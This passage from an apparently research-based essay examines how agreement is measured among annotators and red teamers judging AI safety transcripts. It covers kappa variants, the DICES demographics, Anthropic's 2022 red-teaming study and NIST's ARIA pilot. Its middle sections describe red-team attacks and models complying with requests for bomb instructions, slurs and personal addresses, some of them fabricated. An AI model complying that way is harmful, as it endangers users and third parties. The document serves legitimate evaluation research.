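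Kappa is the better warning here, but the four counts are more informative than any single coefficient. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of joint "yes" labels, divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both annotators. It is 90 per cent in the common-harm set, 29 per cent (4/14) in the rare-harm set, 70 per cent for Mishra and colleagues' annotators, and 11 per cent for the two programs.

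Some recent papers report several agreement statistics together. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question about completeness in only 11.8 per cent of cases, and their agreement was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentages beside the corrected figures because labels in safety tests are often lopsided.

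### More annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two annotators. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971 by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If $n$ annotators label transcript $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose label $j$, the share of pairs that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

Fleiss's kappa uses $P_i$, the share of annotator pairs that agree on transcript $i$. When five annotators split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so $P_i$ = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. The average of $P_i$ over all transcripts replaces $p_o$ in Cohen's formula, and $p_e$ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every transcript.

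Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have this requirement, which makes it useful when annotators skip items or read only part of the set. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same transcript, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected between labels picked at random from the whole set. For labels with no order, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical ratings, researchers can use the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Kraus and Kroll found an alpha of 0.21 in a survey where 80 people each read ten of 50 questions and decided whether answering each one required an opinion or a value judgment.

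With two annotators and complete yes-or-no labels, alpha is close to kappa (0.24 in the rare-harm set). Alpha's chance term pools both annotators' labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's share of "yes" labels separately, so the results differ when one annotator says "yes" more often. James is therefore not quite right to call the two mathematically equivalent in this case.

These statistics describe how well individual annotators agree, but many studies base their conclusions on a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for the panel averages. An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items. Averaging reduces the effect of one annotator's mistake, but not of a mistake the whole panel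 makes.

### Turning a five-point scale into yes or no

Annotators often rate harm on a scale, and the organiser later converts the ratings to "yes" or "no". In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) did this with D3, a collection of social media posts rated for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Following D3's creators, they counted a 3 or higher as offensive. Two raters who gave a 2 and a 3 are then counted as disagreeing, while two who gave a 3 and a 5 are counted as agreeing, even though their scores are further apart. Automated scoring also needs a cutoff, such as the six out of ten in Feffer and colleagues' simulations.

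A hypothetical example shows how much the cutoff matters. A strict annotator rates each of 100 transcripts exactly one point higher than a lenient colleague, who gives 70 ones, 20 twos, 5 threes and 5 fours.

| How the ratings are compared | Agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings from 1 to 5 | 0% | Correlation 1.00 |
| Size of the gap between ratings | – | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| "Yes" means 3 or higher | 80% | Cohen's kappa 0.41 |
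| "Yes" means 4 or higher | 95% | Cohen's kappa 0.64 |

The two annotators never give the same rating, but after the conversion they seem to agree on most transcripts. Raising the cutoff increases their apparent agreement even though their ratings haven't changed. The perfect correlation is no more helpful, since it shows only that they ranked the transcripts in the same order. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, counts near misses as partial agreement. The version in the table is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between ratings to the average squared gap expected by chance. It uses the whole scale, but the researcher still has to choose the weights.

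### What a high coefficient leaves open

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.40), "moderate" (0.60) and "substantial" (0.80) to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Moving from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't make labels usable for a new purpose. A team looking for examples of failures may manage well with "fair" agreement, because it can reread every flagged transcript.

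The verbal label for a level of agreement also depends on the coefficient. In the rare-harm set, the same agreement is "fair" by kappa and would be "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, like Vach and Gerke, calls the Landis and Koch labels inappropriate for AC1. Standards also differ between fields. The single-annotator alpha of 0.571 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* would count as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, but is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable.

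Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they may share a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree. They succeeded, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In the invented case of Ines and the detective series, two annotators who both believed that cast lists never count as spoilers would have reached a kappa of 1 whether or not that belief was correct.

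James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments, and that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias. Checking whether a verdict is correct requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an independent expert's judgment or a test of whether the dangerous instructions work. Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness either, since some transcripts are ambiguous.

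### Separating the transcript from the annotator

A single coefficient combines the disagreements caused by ambiguous transcripts with those caused by strict or lenient annotators. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). They had 252 raters in the United States and India judge 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation received between 60 and 104 ratings of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe".

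In one conversation, the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent judged it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the Black raters were stricter in general or were reacting to the subject of lynching.

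A multilevel model uses the ratings of all the other conversations to help answer such questions. In its basic form, the rating that person $i$ gives to conversation $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + \epsilon$$

The term $\alpha$ is a baseline shared by all ratings, $\alpha_i$ is how strict this rater is compared with others, and $\gamma_j$ is how unsafe this conversation tends to look to all raters. Each $X$ records whether the rater belongs to a group, such as women, and its $\beta$ estimates how much membership shifts the rating. The error term $\epsilon$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because the answers have an order but no set distances between them, Homan and colleagues treated the sum as a hidden score and estimated the points on it where a rater's answer changes from "safe" to "unsure" and from "unsure" to "unsafe".

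The model accounted for 58.8 per cent of the variation in that score with only the rater and conversation terms. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the figure only to 60.4 per cent, although these five variables accounted for 28.1 per cent on their own. They mostly explained differences that the simpler model had already assigned to individual raters or conversations. The 28.1 per cent overstates the role of the raters' backgrounds, because the phase made the largest difference and the last phase used a new set of conversations.

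Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe". The effect of age is unclear because the text describes fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, while a figure caption describes fewer "unsafe" ones. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters.

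A group term of this kind measures whether the group's members are stricter on average. To capture a group's reaction to a particular subject, such as lynching, a model must let the group's effect vary between conversations. Homan and colleagues explain how to add a term that does this, but none of the main models they report includes it. Two of those models do let raters differ in how they respond to the severity of the harm.

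### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups can be equally strict on average and still object to different conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore compared how well raters agree with members of their own group and with everyone else. They measured agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between groups with cross-replication reliability, a similar statistic that pairs raters inside the group with raters outside it. Their group association index is alpha divided by cross-replication reliability. A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

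They applied it to the 350 conversations from the last phase of Homan and colleagues' data, which all 104 American raters had judged.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

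The Asian women agreed with one another less than with people outside their group, so their average does not represent a shared point of view. White men had the highest index, and Prabhakaran and colleagues say they were cohesive because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

Groups of nine can produce such figures by chance. To check, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving the ratings in place, and counted how often a random group gave a result as extreme as the real one. All four indices in the table were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but only the index for White men remained significant after the researchers corrected for having tested many groups.

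The index can also be high when agreement is low. In the D3 posts, raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an agreement of only 0.137 with one another, but their index was 2.2 because their agreement with outsiders was even lower, at 0.061. Which groups differed also depended on the material. Age made no significant difference by itself in the chatbot conversations, but in the D3 posts raters aged 18 to 30 agreed with one another slightly more than with older raters, and several world regions showed larger differences.

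## The red teamer's verdict and the annotator's verdict on the same conversation

Homan and colleagues' raters judged conversations they had not taken part in. Some organisers also ask the person who carried out the attack how it went. Anthropic did this in 2022 and asked later readers the same question, so its two sets of verdicts can be compared directly. NIST collected both kinds of verdict in its ARIA pilot, but it asked red teamers and annotators different questions, so its figures are harder to interpret than they look.

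### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but the study is still useful for how it collected verdicts.

Anthropic told the red teamers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. It deliberately left them to decide what counted as harmful. Before each attack, the red teamer wrote a short description of their plan. The conversation usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn the model produced two replies, and the red teamer picked the more harmful one. At the end, the red teamer rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

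The software assigned each red teamer a model at random without revealing which it was. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and in four types:

- A plain model had only one sample conversation to show it how to act as an assistant.
- A prompted model had 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
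- A rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, and a scoring program passed on the two it ranked least harmful.
- A model trained with human feedback had learned, by reinforcement learning, to write replies that the same kind of scoring program rated highly.

Red teamers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. About 50 people made about 80 per cent of the attacks, so the self-ratings are largely the opinions of a small group. The researchers' main results remained after they adjusted for each red teamer's skill, the harmfulness of the written plan and the recruitment website.

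### How choosing the worse reply shapes the transcript

The reply that the red teamer picked became part of the conversation, and the model's next reply built on it. Suppose each reply has an independent 10 per cent chance of being harmful. In a four-turn conversation with one reply per turn, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. With two replies per turn and a red teamer who always picks the worse one, it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The real difference may be larger, because a model that has gone along with one bad request may keep doing so.

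This suited Anthropic, which wanted to find harmful replies quickly and needed pairs of better and worse replies for training. But an ordinary user gets one reply at a time, so the transcripts make the models look worse than they would in normal use. The transcripts also aren't equivalent across models, because a plain model's transcript contains the worse of two ordinary replies, while a rejection-sampling model's contains the worse of the two that looked safest out of 16.

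The procedure also gave the red teamer information that a reader of the conversation lacks. If the model wrote one refusal and one set of instructions, the red teamer saw both and might think the model had partly resisted, while someone who reads only the chosen replies would think it had complied.

### A second reading of 1,000 transcripts

To check whether others agreed with the red teamers, Anthropic took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model trained with human feedback. Three annotators read each transcript and rated the attack on the same 0 to 4 scale the red teamers had used, answering a similar question.

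Agreement among the red teamer and three annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red teamer. They called the agreement "poor to fair", although 0.49 and 0.55 would count as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The last two figures allow a rough estimate of how well the red teamers agreed with the annotators. Fleiss's kappa is calculated from the share of pairs that agree, and three of the six pairs among four people include the red teamer. The overall 0.49 should therefore lie about midway between the figure for pairs of annotators (0.55) and the figure for pairs that include the red teamer, which would be about 0.43. This estimate ignores small changes in the correction for chance agreement, but it suggests that a red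 teamer and an annotator disagreed only somewhat more than two annotators did, and that most of the disagreement would have been there without the red teamer.

Part of the small difference may have come from the working arrangements. The annotators all came from the freelance website Upwork and shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and swap examples, while nearly all the red teamers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The annotators may have settled on a shared idea of what counts as "something bad" that the red teamers had no part in forming. Kappa measures only how much raters agree, so it doesn't show whether the red teamers rated their own attacks more generously than the annotators did.

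### Model size and the preference score

Anthropic had another measure of success, a score from the program that ranked replies for the rejection-sampling models. The researchers trained this program, called a preference model, on the red teamers' choices between replies from the largest prompted model. In the usual design, the difference between two replies' scores predicts which one a person would find less harmful:

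$$P(A \text{ less harmful than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 0, the predicted chance that a person would call A less harmful is 88 per cent. To score a conversation, the researchers scored each of the model's replies in context and used the lowest score.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, and the red teamers always compared two replies to the same message. They never had to decide whether a racist joke in one conversation was worse than burglary tips in another. The program's ranking of conversations about different subjects therefore depends on how well it generalises from these narrower comparisons.

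By both the self-ratings and the preference score, rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, and prompted models were about as easy to attack as plain ones. The self-ratings showed no clear trend as models grew, but by the preference score, larger models trained with human feedback were steadily harder to attack, and the largest did as well as the rejection-sampling model of the same size.

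The trend in the score is weak evidence by itself, because those models had been trained to maximise it. A larger model may be better at finding replies that the program rates highly, and its score would then rise even if people found the replies no less harmful. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they expected such models to score well by design. The rejection-sampling models had a similar advantage, since the program chose their replies, but the red teamers also found those models hard to attack. No human verdict in the study supports the trend for the models trained with human feedback.

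The trend could still be real. A red teamer who has met three refusals might count one rude remark as a success, while someone attacking a more compliant model might count only something worse. If red teamers adjusted their standards like this, their ratings would stay flat while the models improved. The three annotators might have settled the question by reading transcripts from models of all sizes without knowing which was which, but Anthropic gave them only transcripts from the largest models.

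### What NIST asked red teamers and annotators

NIST's pilot, ARIA 0.1, produced 508 annotated dialogues with the seven applications that Amironesei and colleagues describe. Besides the television spoilers scenario, the pilot included Meal Planner and Pathfinder. In Meal Planner, red teamers tried to make the application suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules. In Pathfinder, a travel planner, they tried to make it confidently give false travel information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

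In NIST (2025), an application violated its guardrail, the rule for what it may and may not tell users, if it gave out prohibited content or withheld permitted content. The instructions invited red teamers to try to cause both kinds of violation. A television application that refused to name another series with the same actor would therefore have broken the rule, although many people would call that refusal overcautious rather than unsafe.

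The organisers seem to have redefined the annotator's job before the pilot. In June, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) wrote in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that assessors would judge whether both the attacks and the strategy behind them succeeded. By December, the ARIA design document had barred annotators from analysing intent, so they could hardly judge a strategy. It also kept the questionnaires separate from the dialogues to avoid influencing the labels.

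After each scenario, red teamers filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort it took to produce a violation, and whether it was obvious when one had occurred. For the last question, they could answer "most of the time", "sometimes" or "rarely", and NIST told anyone who was unsure to choose "rarely". The "rarely" answers therefore mix people who found most violations hard to spot with people who were unsure.

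Seven annotators labelled whole dialogues, while red teamers counted separate attacks. Four of the annotators answered the questions about risk, including whether the application had violated its guardrail. Pairs of annotators judged qualities such as how useful, natural or padded the replies were.

### The guardrail labels before and after calibration

NIST published two sets of answers to the question of whether the application had violated its guardrail.

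| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

"No determination" means that the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question and so never reached this one.

Calibration means bringing annotators to a shared reading of the rules. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei outlines how NIST meant to do this. Annotators first applied the labels, then gave feedback that helped refine the process, and a second level of review checked the quality of the work. This general description doesn't show which labels the annotators reconsidered, or whether they reached the 267 final labels by discussion, by rereading or by dropping doubtful cases.

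The 267 calibrated labels are too few to cover all 508 dialogues even once, so annotators cannot have reviewed every dialogue and withdrawn 136 of their 185 "yes" labels. The calibrated labels may come from a subset with more or fewer violations than the rest. The 964 original labels average nearly two per dialogue, so several of the 185 "yes" labels may concern the same conversation.

Even the size of the drop depends on whether undecided labels are counted. Before calibration, "yes" made up 29 per cent of the "yes" and "no" labels, but only 19 per cent of all 964 labels. After calibration, it made up 18 per cent of the "yes" and "no" labels. If annotators had changed every undecided label to "no" and left the others alone, the 29 per cent would have fallen to 19. Something like this may explain much of the apparent drop, but we can't confirm it from the totals, which don't show how each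 dialogue's label changed.

Neither percentage estimates how often red teamers succeeded, since the dialogues also came from field testers and automated scripts.

### How NIST combined the verdicts into scores

NIST turned the questionnaires and labels into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the method a measurement tree. The bottom level contains single answers, such as one red teamer's count of successful attacks or one annotator's label. The next level combines all answers to the same question. Above that, one score combines the testers' answers and another combines the annotators' answers. The next level combines these two scores into one for the type of test, either red teaming or field testing. The overall score is the highest of the scores for red teaming, field testing and scripted tests.

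A worked example in NIST's *ARIA* slides shows how combining users' answers can hide a minority opinion. Three users answer a question on a scale from 0 to 4, and two give a 0 while the third gives a 1. The method takes the median, or middle, answer, which is 0, so the 1 has no effect. The same users answer another question with 2, 4 and 3, for a median of 3, or 0.75 of the maximum. Their combined score is the average of 0 and 0.75, or 0.375.

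In the pilot, NIST published scores for three of the applications. Application A planned travel, B answered questions about television, and C planned meals.

| Application | Red teaming: annotators | Red teaming: red teamers | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: field testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meals | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

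Annotators gave the higher score in five of the six pairs, but this does not show that they saw problems the testers missed. The scores in each pair combine answers to different questions. They are also averages over many sessions, so the two scores could be equal even if annotators and testers reached opposite verdicts on every conversation.

The red teamers' score combines two of their answers, the number of successful attacks and how relevant the application's replies were. The meal planner scored 1.89 on the first and 4.20 on the second, so most of its perceived risk score reflects replies the red teamers found irrelevant. The score doesn't use the number of attacks tried. Unless NIST accounted for that when converting the counts to the ten-point scale, three successes in three attempts counted the same as three in thirty.

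The annotators' red-teaming score combines eight or nine questions, including some about whether the dialogue was natural and whether replies contained unnecessary information. Red teamers also rated whether the application seemed machinelike or humanlike, but NIST left that answer out of the red teamers' score.

Some of the annotators' questions may not have measured the applications. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, although they did different jobs and ran on different models. The scores are more likely this close because of the question, or the small number of labels (65 for the whole category across the pilot), than because the applications gave equal amounts of superfluous information. The field testers' score didn't include a matching question.

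The field-testing columns also use different averages. The published figures show that the annotators' score is the mean of their question scores, while the field testers' score is the median of theirs. The testers appear harsher than the annotators only for the television application, where the testers' score is 5.00. Their five question scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If both scores were means, the annotators' 3.58 would be slightly higher than the testers' 3.33.

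For the travel application, two changes to the scoring nearly close the gap. Taking the mean of the field testers' question scores raises their score from 1.67 to 2.33, and leaving out the question about superfluous information lowers the annotators' score from 3.06 to 2.34. Dropping a question because it widens the gap would be a poor way to run an evaluation, but these changes show how much of the gap can come from how the scores are calculated.

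The choice of average also affected the television application's overall score. NIST reported 4.29, which came from field testing. If NIST had used means throughout, field testing would have scored 3.46, and the overall score would have been the 3.55 from red teaming. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the field testers' 5.00 may reflect dissatisfaction. But 5.00 is the middle answer on a seven-point scale rescaled to 0–10, so the typical field tester was probably lukewarm about how helpful, complete and satisfying the application was.

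It is fairer to compare only the questions about the guardrail itself.

| Application | Red teaming: annotators on violations | Red teaming: successful attacks | Field testing: annotators on violations | Field testing: testers who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 3.87 | 1.98 | 3.42 | 3.33 |
| B, television | 5.40 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| C, meals | 4.24 | 1.89 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

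In red teaming, annotators scored violations higher than red teamers scored their own successes for all three applications. If red teamers had exaggerated their successes, we would expect the opposite. But one column is based on labels and the other on counts, so a score of 4 may not mean the same thing in both.

The last two columns approximate what the pilot plan called the "exposure-perception gap", the difference between what annotators found in a dialogue and what field testers believed they had seen. The gap looks large for television, where the typical field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, while annotators scored violations at 3.26.

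One explanation is that people who haven't watched a series don't always recognise a spoiler. A remark that a character "later regrets trusting her brother" may seem like background until they see the relevant episode. The annotators could check such remarks against reference material. They were also supposed to count permitted information that the application withheld, which the field testers' question didn't cover. As in NIST's worked example, a median of zero would also hide a minority of field testers who did notice spoilers.

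The near match for travel, 3.42 from the annotators and 3.33 from the field testers, is no more reliable. The field testers' question had four answers, and 3.33 corresponds to plain "disagree", so the typical field tester denied that the application had given false information, whatever the annotators' similar score means.

NIST decided which questions would count toward the scores only after testing ended, and it plans to align the questionnaires with the annotation questions when it designs later evaluations. Greenberg and colleagues also warn against ranking the applications by these scores, which have no measure of uncertainty. The opinions used in the scores came from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

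### When to believe the red teamer

A red teamer knows things that aren't in the transcript. Ines's transcript, for example, didn't show her aim or the first session she abandoned. Other red teamers may use a slang word for a drug or ask for one harmless-looking part of a longer recipe. An annotator who follows ARIA's rules and doesn't guess at intent may judge the reply harmless, even though the red teamer got what he or she was after.

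An annotator with reference material, though, may know more about the subject matter than the red teamer. A red teamer who has never been to Baltimore may report a real landmark as invented, or fail to notice an invented one.

Sometimes neither the red teamer nor the annotator knows enough to judge whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to tell if the answers would work. Another 916 attacks tried to extract personal information, and the researchers found that some of the addresses in the replies were fabricated. A red teamer who asked for a stranger's address and received one could reasonably have given the attack a 4, and an annotator could have agreed. Only checking the address against an outside source would show that it was fabricated, though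 it would still be worth recording that the model complied with the request.

The way workers were paid is another reason to be cautious about their self-ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded. They had no financial reason to exaggerate their success, but they could earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter. The fixed fee therefore encouraged repetition, as paying for each success might also have done. Even if workers rated each of these conversations honestly, the ratings count one idea many times.

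Pride and effort are harder to assess. A red teamer who has spent half an hour on a trick would presumably like to believe it worked, and may also want to please the organiser by reporting many successes. Anthropic's red teamers reported no success in about two-thirds of attacks and chose 0 more often than any other rating, which is some reassurance. But that doesn't rule out wishful thinking in close cases, where a reply was rude but mild, or dangerous in tone but vague. ARIA's questionnaire could help detect it. If red teamers who reported high effort also claimed more successes that annotators rejected, effort would be a likely cause, unless the harder attacks also produced more ambiguous replies. Testing this would require matching each red teamer's answers to the labels on their own dialogues, because averages for whole applications cannot show the connection.

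## Why two annotators of one transcript disagree

Anthropic's three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.55 with one another. None of them knew the red teamers' plans or had seen the replies the red teamers discarded, so their disagreement must have come from how they understood and judged the text.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why annotators disagree: they make mistakes, they read an unclear rule differently, or they hold different values. Any of these could have made the annotators disagree in the invented case of Ines. One annotator might skim the transcript and miss the sentence about the actress leaving. Two careful annotators might disagree over whether a rule about later events covers casting news, as they did in the example. Or they might agree that it does but disagree about whether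 such a faint hint spoils anything for a viewer.

An organiser needs to know why annotators disagreed. Training and checking reduce mistakes, and clearer wording helps when people read a rule differently, but when their values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count. These causes also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that answers should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is vague, and making it precise would require choosing whose idea of equality to use.

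### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

The obvious way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them. But written reasons take time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to infer each annotator's working rules from the labels alone, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a large set of conversations and lists the words and phrases that matter for safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For their first dataset this left 483 concepts.
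2. A program marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The marks record what the text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, and they are the same for every annotator.
3. The researchers fit a simple model to each annotator's labels, which predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the marks.
4. They compare two annotators by listing the concepts or rules that appear in one person's model but not in the other's.

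They used two kinds of model in the third step. One gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts that are present:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_m c_m)}}, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is its weight for this annotator, and $b$ is a negative starting value. Suppose $b$ is −3, and "weapon" and "model complies" each have a weight of 2. A text with one of these concepts has a 27 per cent chance of an "unsafe" label, and a text with both has a 73 per cent chance. The other kind of model consists of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and the model complies". In both kinds, a text is safe by default, and concepts can only count towards an "unsafe" label.

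To check the method, the researchers created two artificial annotators by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. The comparison recovered this difference. The concepts found only in the first annotator's model were all about drugs, and those found only in the second's were all about weapons. This was an easy test, since few human annotators differ so sharply.

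The models were worse at predicting individual labels. When five language models were the annotators, the weighted version correctly predicted 73 to 82 per cent of new labels on conversations about drugs and weapons, and 74 to 79 per cent on a second dataset. The "more than 80 per cent" in the paper's abstract is therefore true of only some annotators. The rule version, which the researchers later used to model human annotators, found only 48 to 62 per cent of the answers that the annotators had called unsafe in the second dataset. A rule's absence from an annotator's model is therefore weak evidence that the annotator doesn't apply it.

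The researchers also edited texts to remove the concepts that seemed to have caused an "unsafe" label, then checked whether the annotator changed its verdict. The annotator and its model agreed on most of the edited texts. Sometimes, though, the editing program only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

They then studied human labels from DICES, the 2023 dataset that Homan and colleagues had used. They used the same 350 conversations as Prabhakaran and colleagues, with labels from 123 people and a reference label from safety experts. For each person, they looked for rules that didn't appear in a model fitted to the experts' labels.

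### Mistakes in doing the task

The DICES raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task.

Some of these raters may have understood the task. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate about 50 generated images each for harm, with the prompt for each image shown beside it, and received 5,372 optional comments. The researchers told annotators to concentrate on the image, but many commented on the prompt as well. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes."

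Someone who writes that is clearly judging the prompt separately from the image. If the form allows only one score, they may give a low one for the image or a high one for the prompt, and a researcher may take a high score for a mistake. Asking about the prompt and the answer separately, as Mishra and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Annotators also make mistakes because they don't know the subject. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople missed differences that physicians saw. Experts mostly agree when the question has a fixed answer. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, two specialists marked 600 diagnoses by language models as correct or incorrect and agreed on 574, with a kappa of 0.90. Most of the 26 disagreements concerned synonyms or closely related terms.

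In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians scored the accuracy of answers with an intraclass correlation of 0.852. The wide range in accuracy raised this figure, because intraclass correlation is higher when the items differ a lot. The physicians gave GPT-4 an average of 4.77 and the weakest model 2.64, and a gap that wide makes it easier to agree on which answer is worse.

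A medical qualification doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their weighted kappas with the agreed reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. They were classifying patients, not rating a chatbot, but a clinician who scored 0.15 could hardly be trusted to mark a chatbot's answers to the same cases. An organiser could check each expert's accuracy beforehand with a few cases whose answers are known.

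### What the rating form left out

Wang and colleagues used a form to ask annotators whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, but the annotators' comments were often about something else. They mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times, and 168 comments expressed confusion. Annotators mentioned fear most often for violent images, and next most often for images they had not considered harmful.

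Some annotators also treated poor image quality as a kind of harm. One saw a distorted face as a harmless glitch, while another, looking at a different image, took the distortion as a sign of pain. The form had no question about quality, so annotators recorded such reactions in the harm score or not at all. Text has no exact equivalent, but an annotator might similarly mark a cold or garbled reply to a distressed user as unsafe while unable to name a rule it broke.

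Most safety forms also don't specify whose harm annotators should consider. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate harm to themselves and harm to other people separately, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Harm to me | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

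Black and White annotators differed by 0.39 when rating harm to themselves, but by only 0.19 when rating harm to others. If a form asks only "How harmful is this?", two people with the same opinion may give different scores because one is thinking of herself and the other of a stranger. The contrast between men and women was nearly the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so women's higher scores didn't come only from images that showed women.

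Wang and colleagues also state that annotators were more consistent about harm to self than about harm to others. The agreement scores they print suggest the opposite, at 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others.

The comments show what kinds of reasons the form missed, but not how common each was. A third of the annotators wrote nothing, while 90 people commented on more than 20 images each and wrote at least 35 per cent of the comments. The researchers couldn't ask anyone to explain further. They also used GPT-4o to detect moral reasoning in the comments, and found slightly lower agreement where annotators wrote about care or purity. That result needs confirming, because GPT-4o had done poorly at this task on posts already labelled by people.

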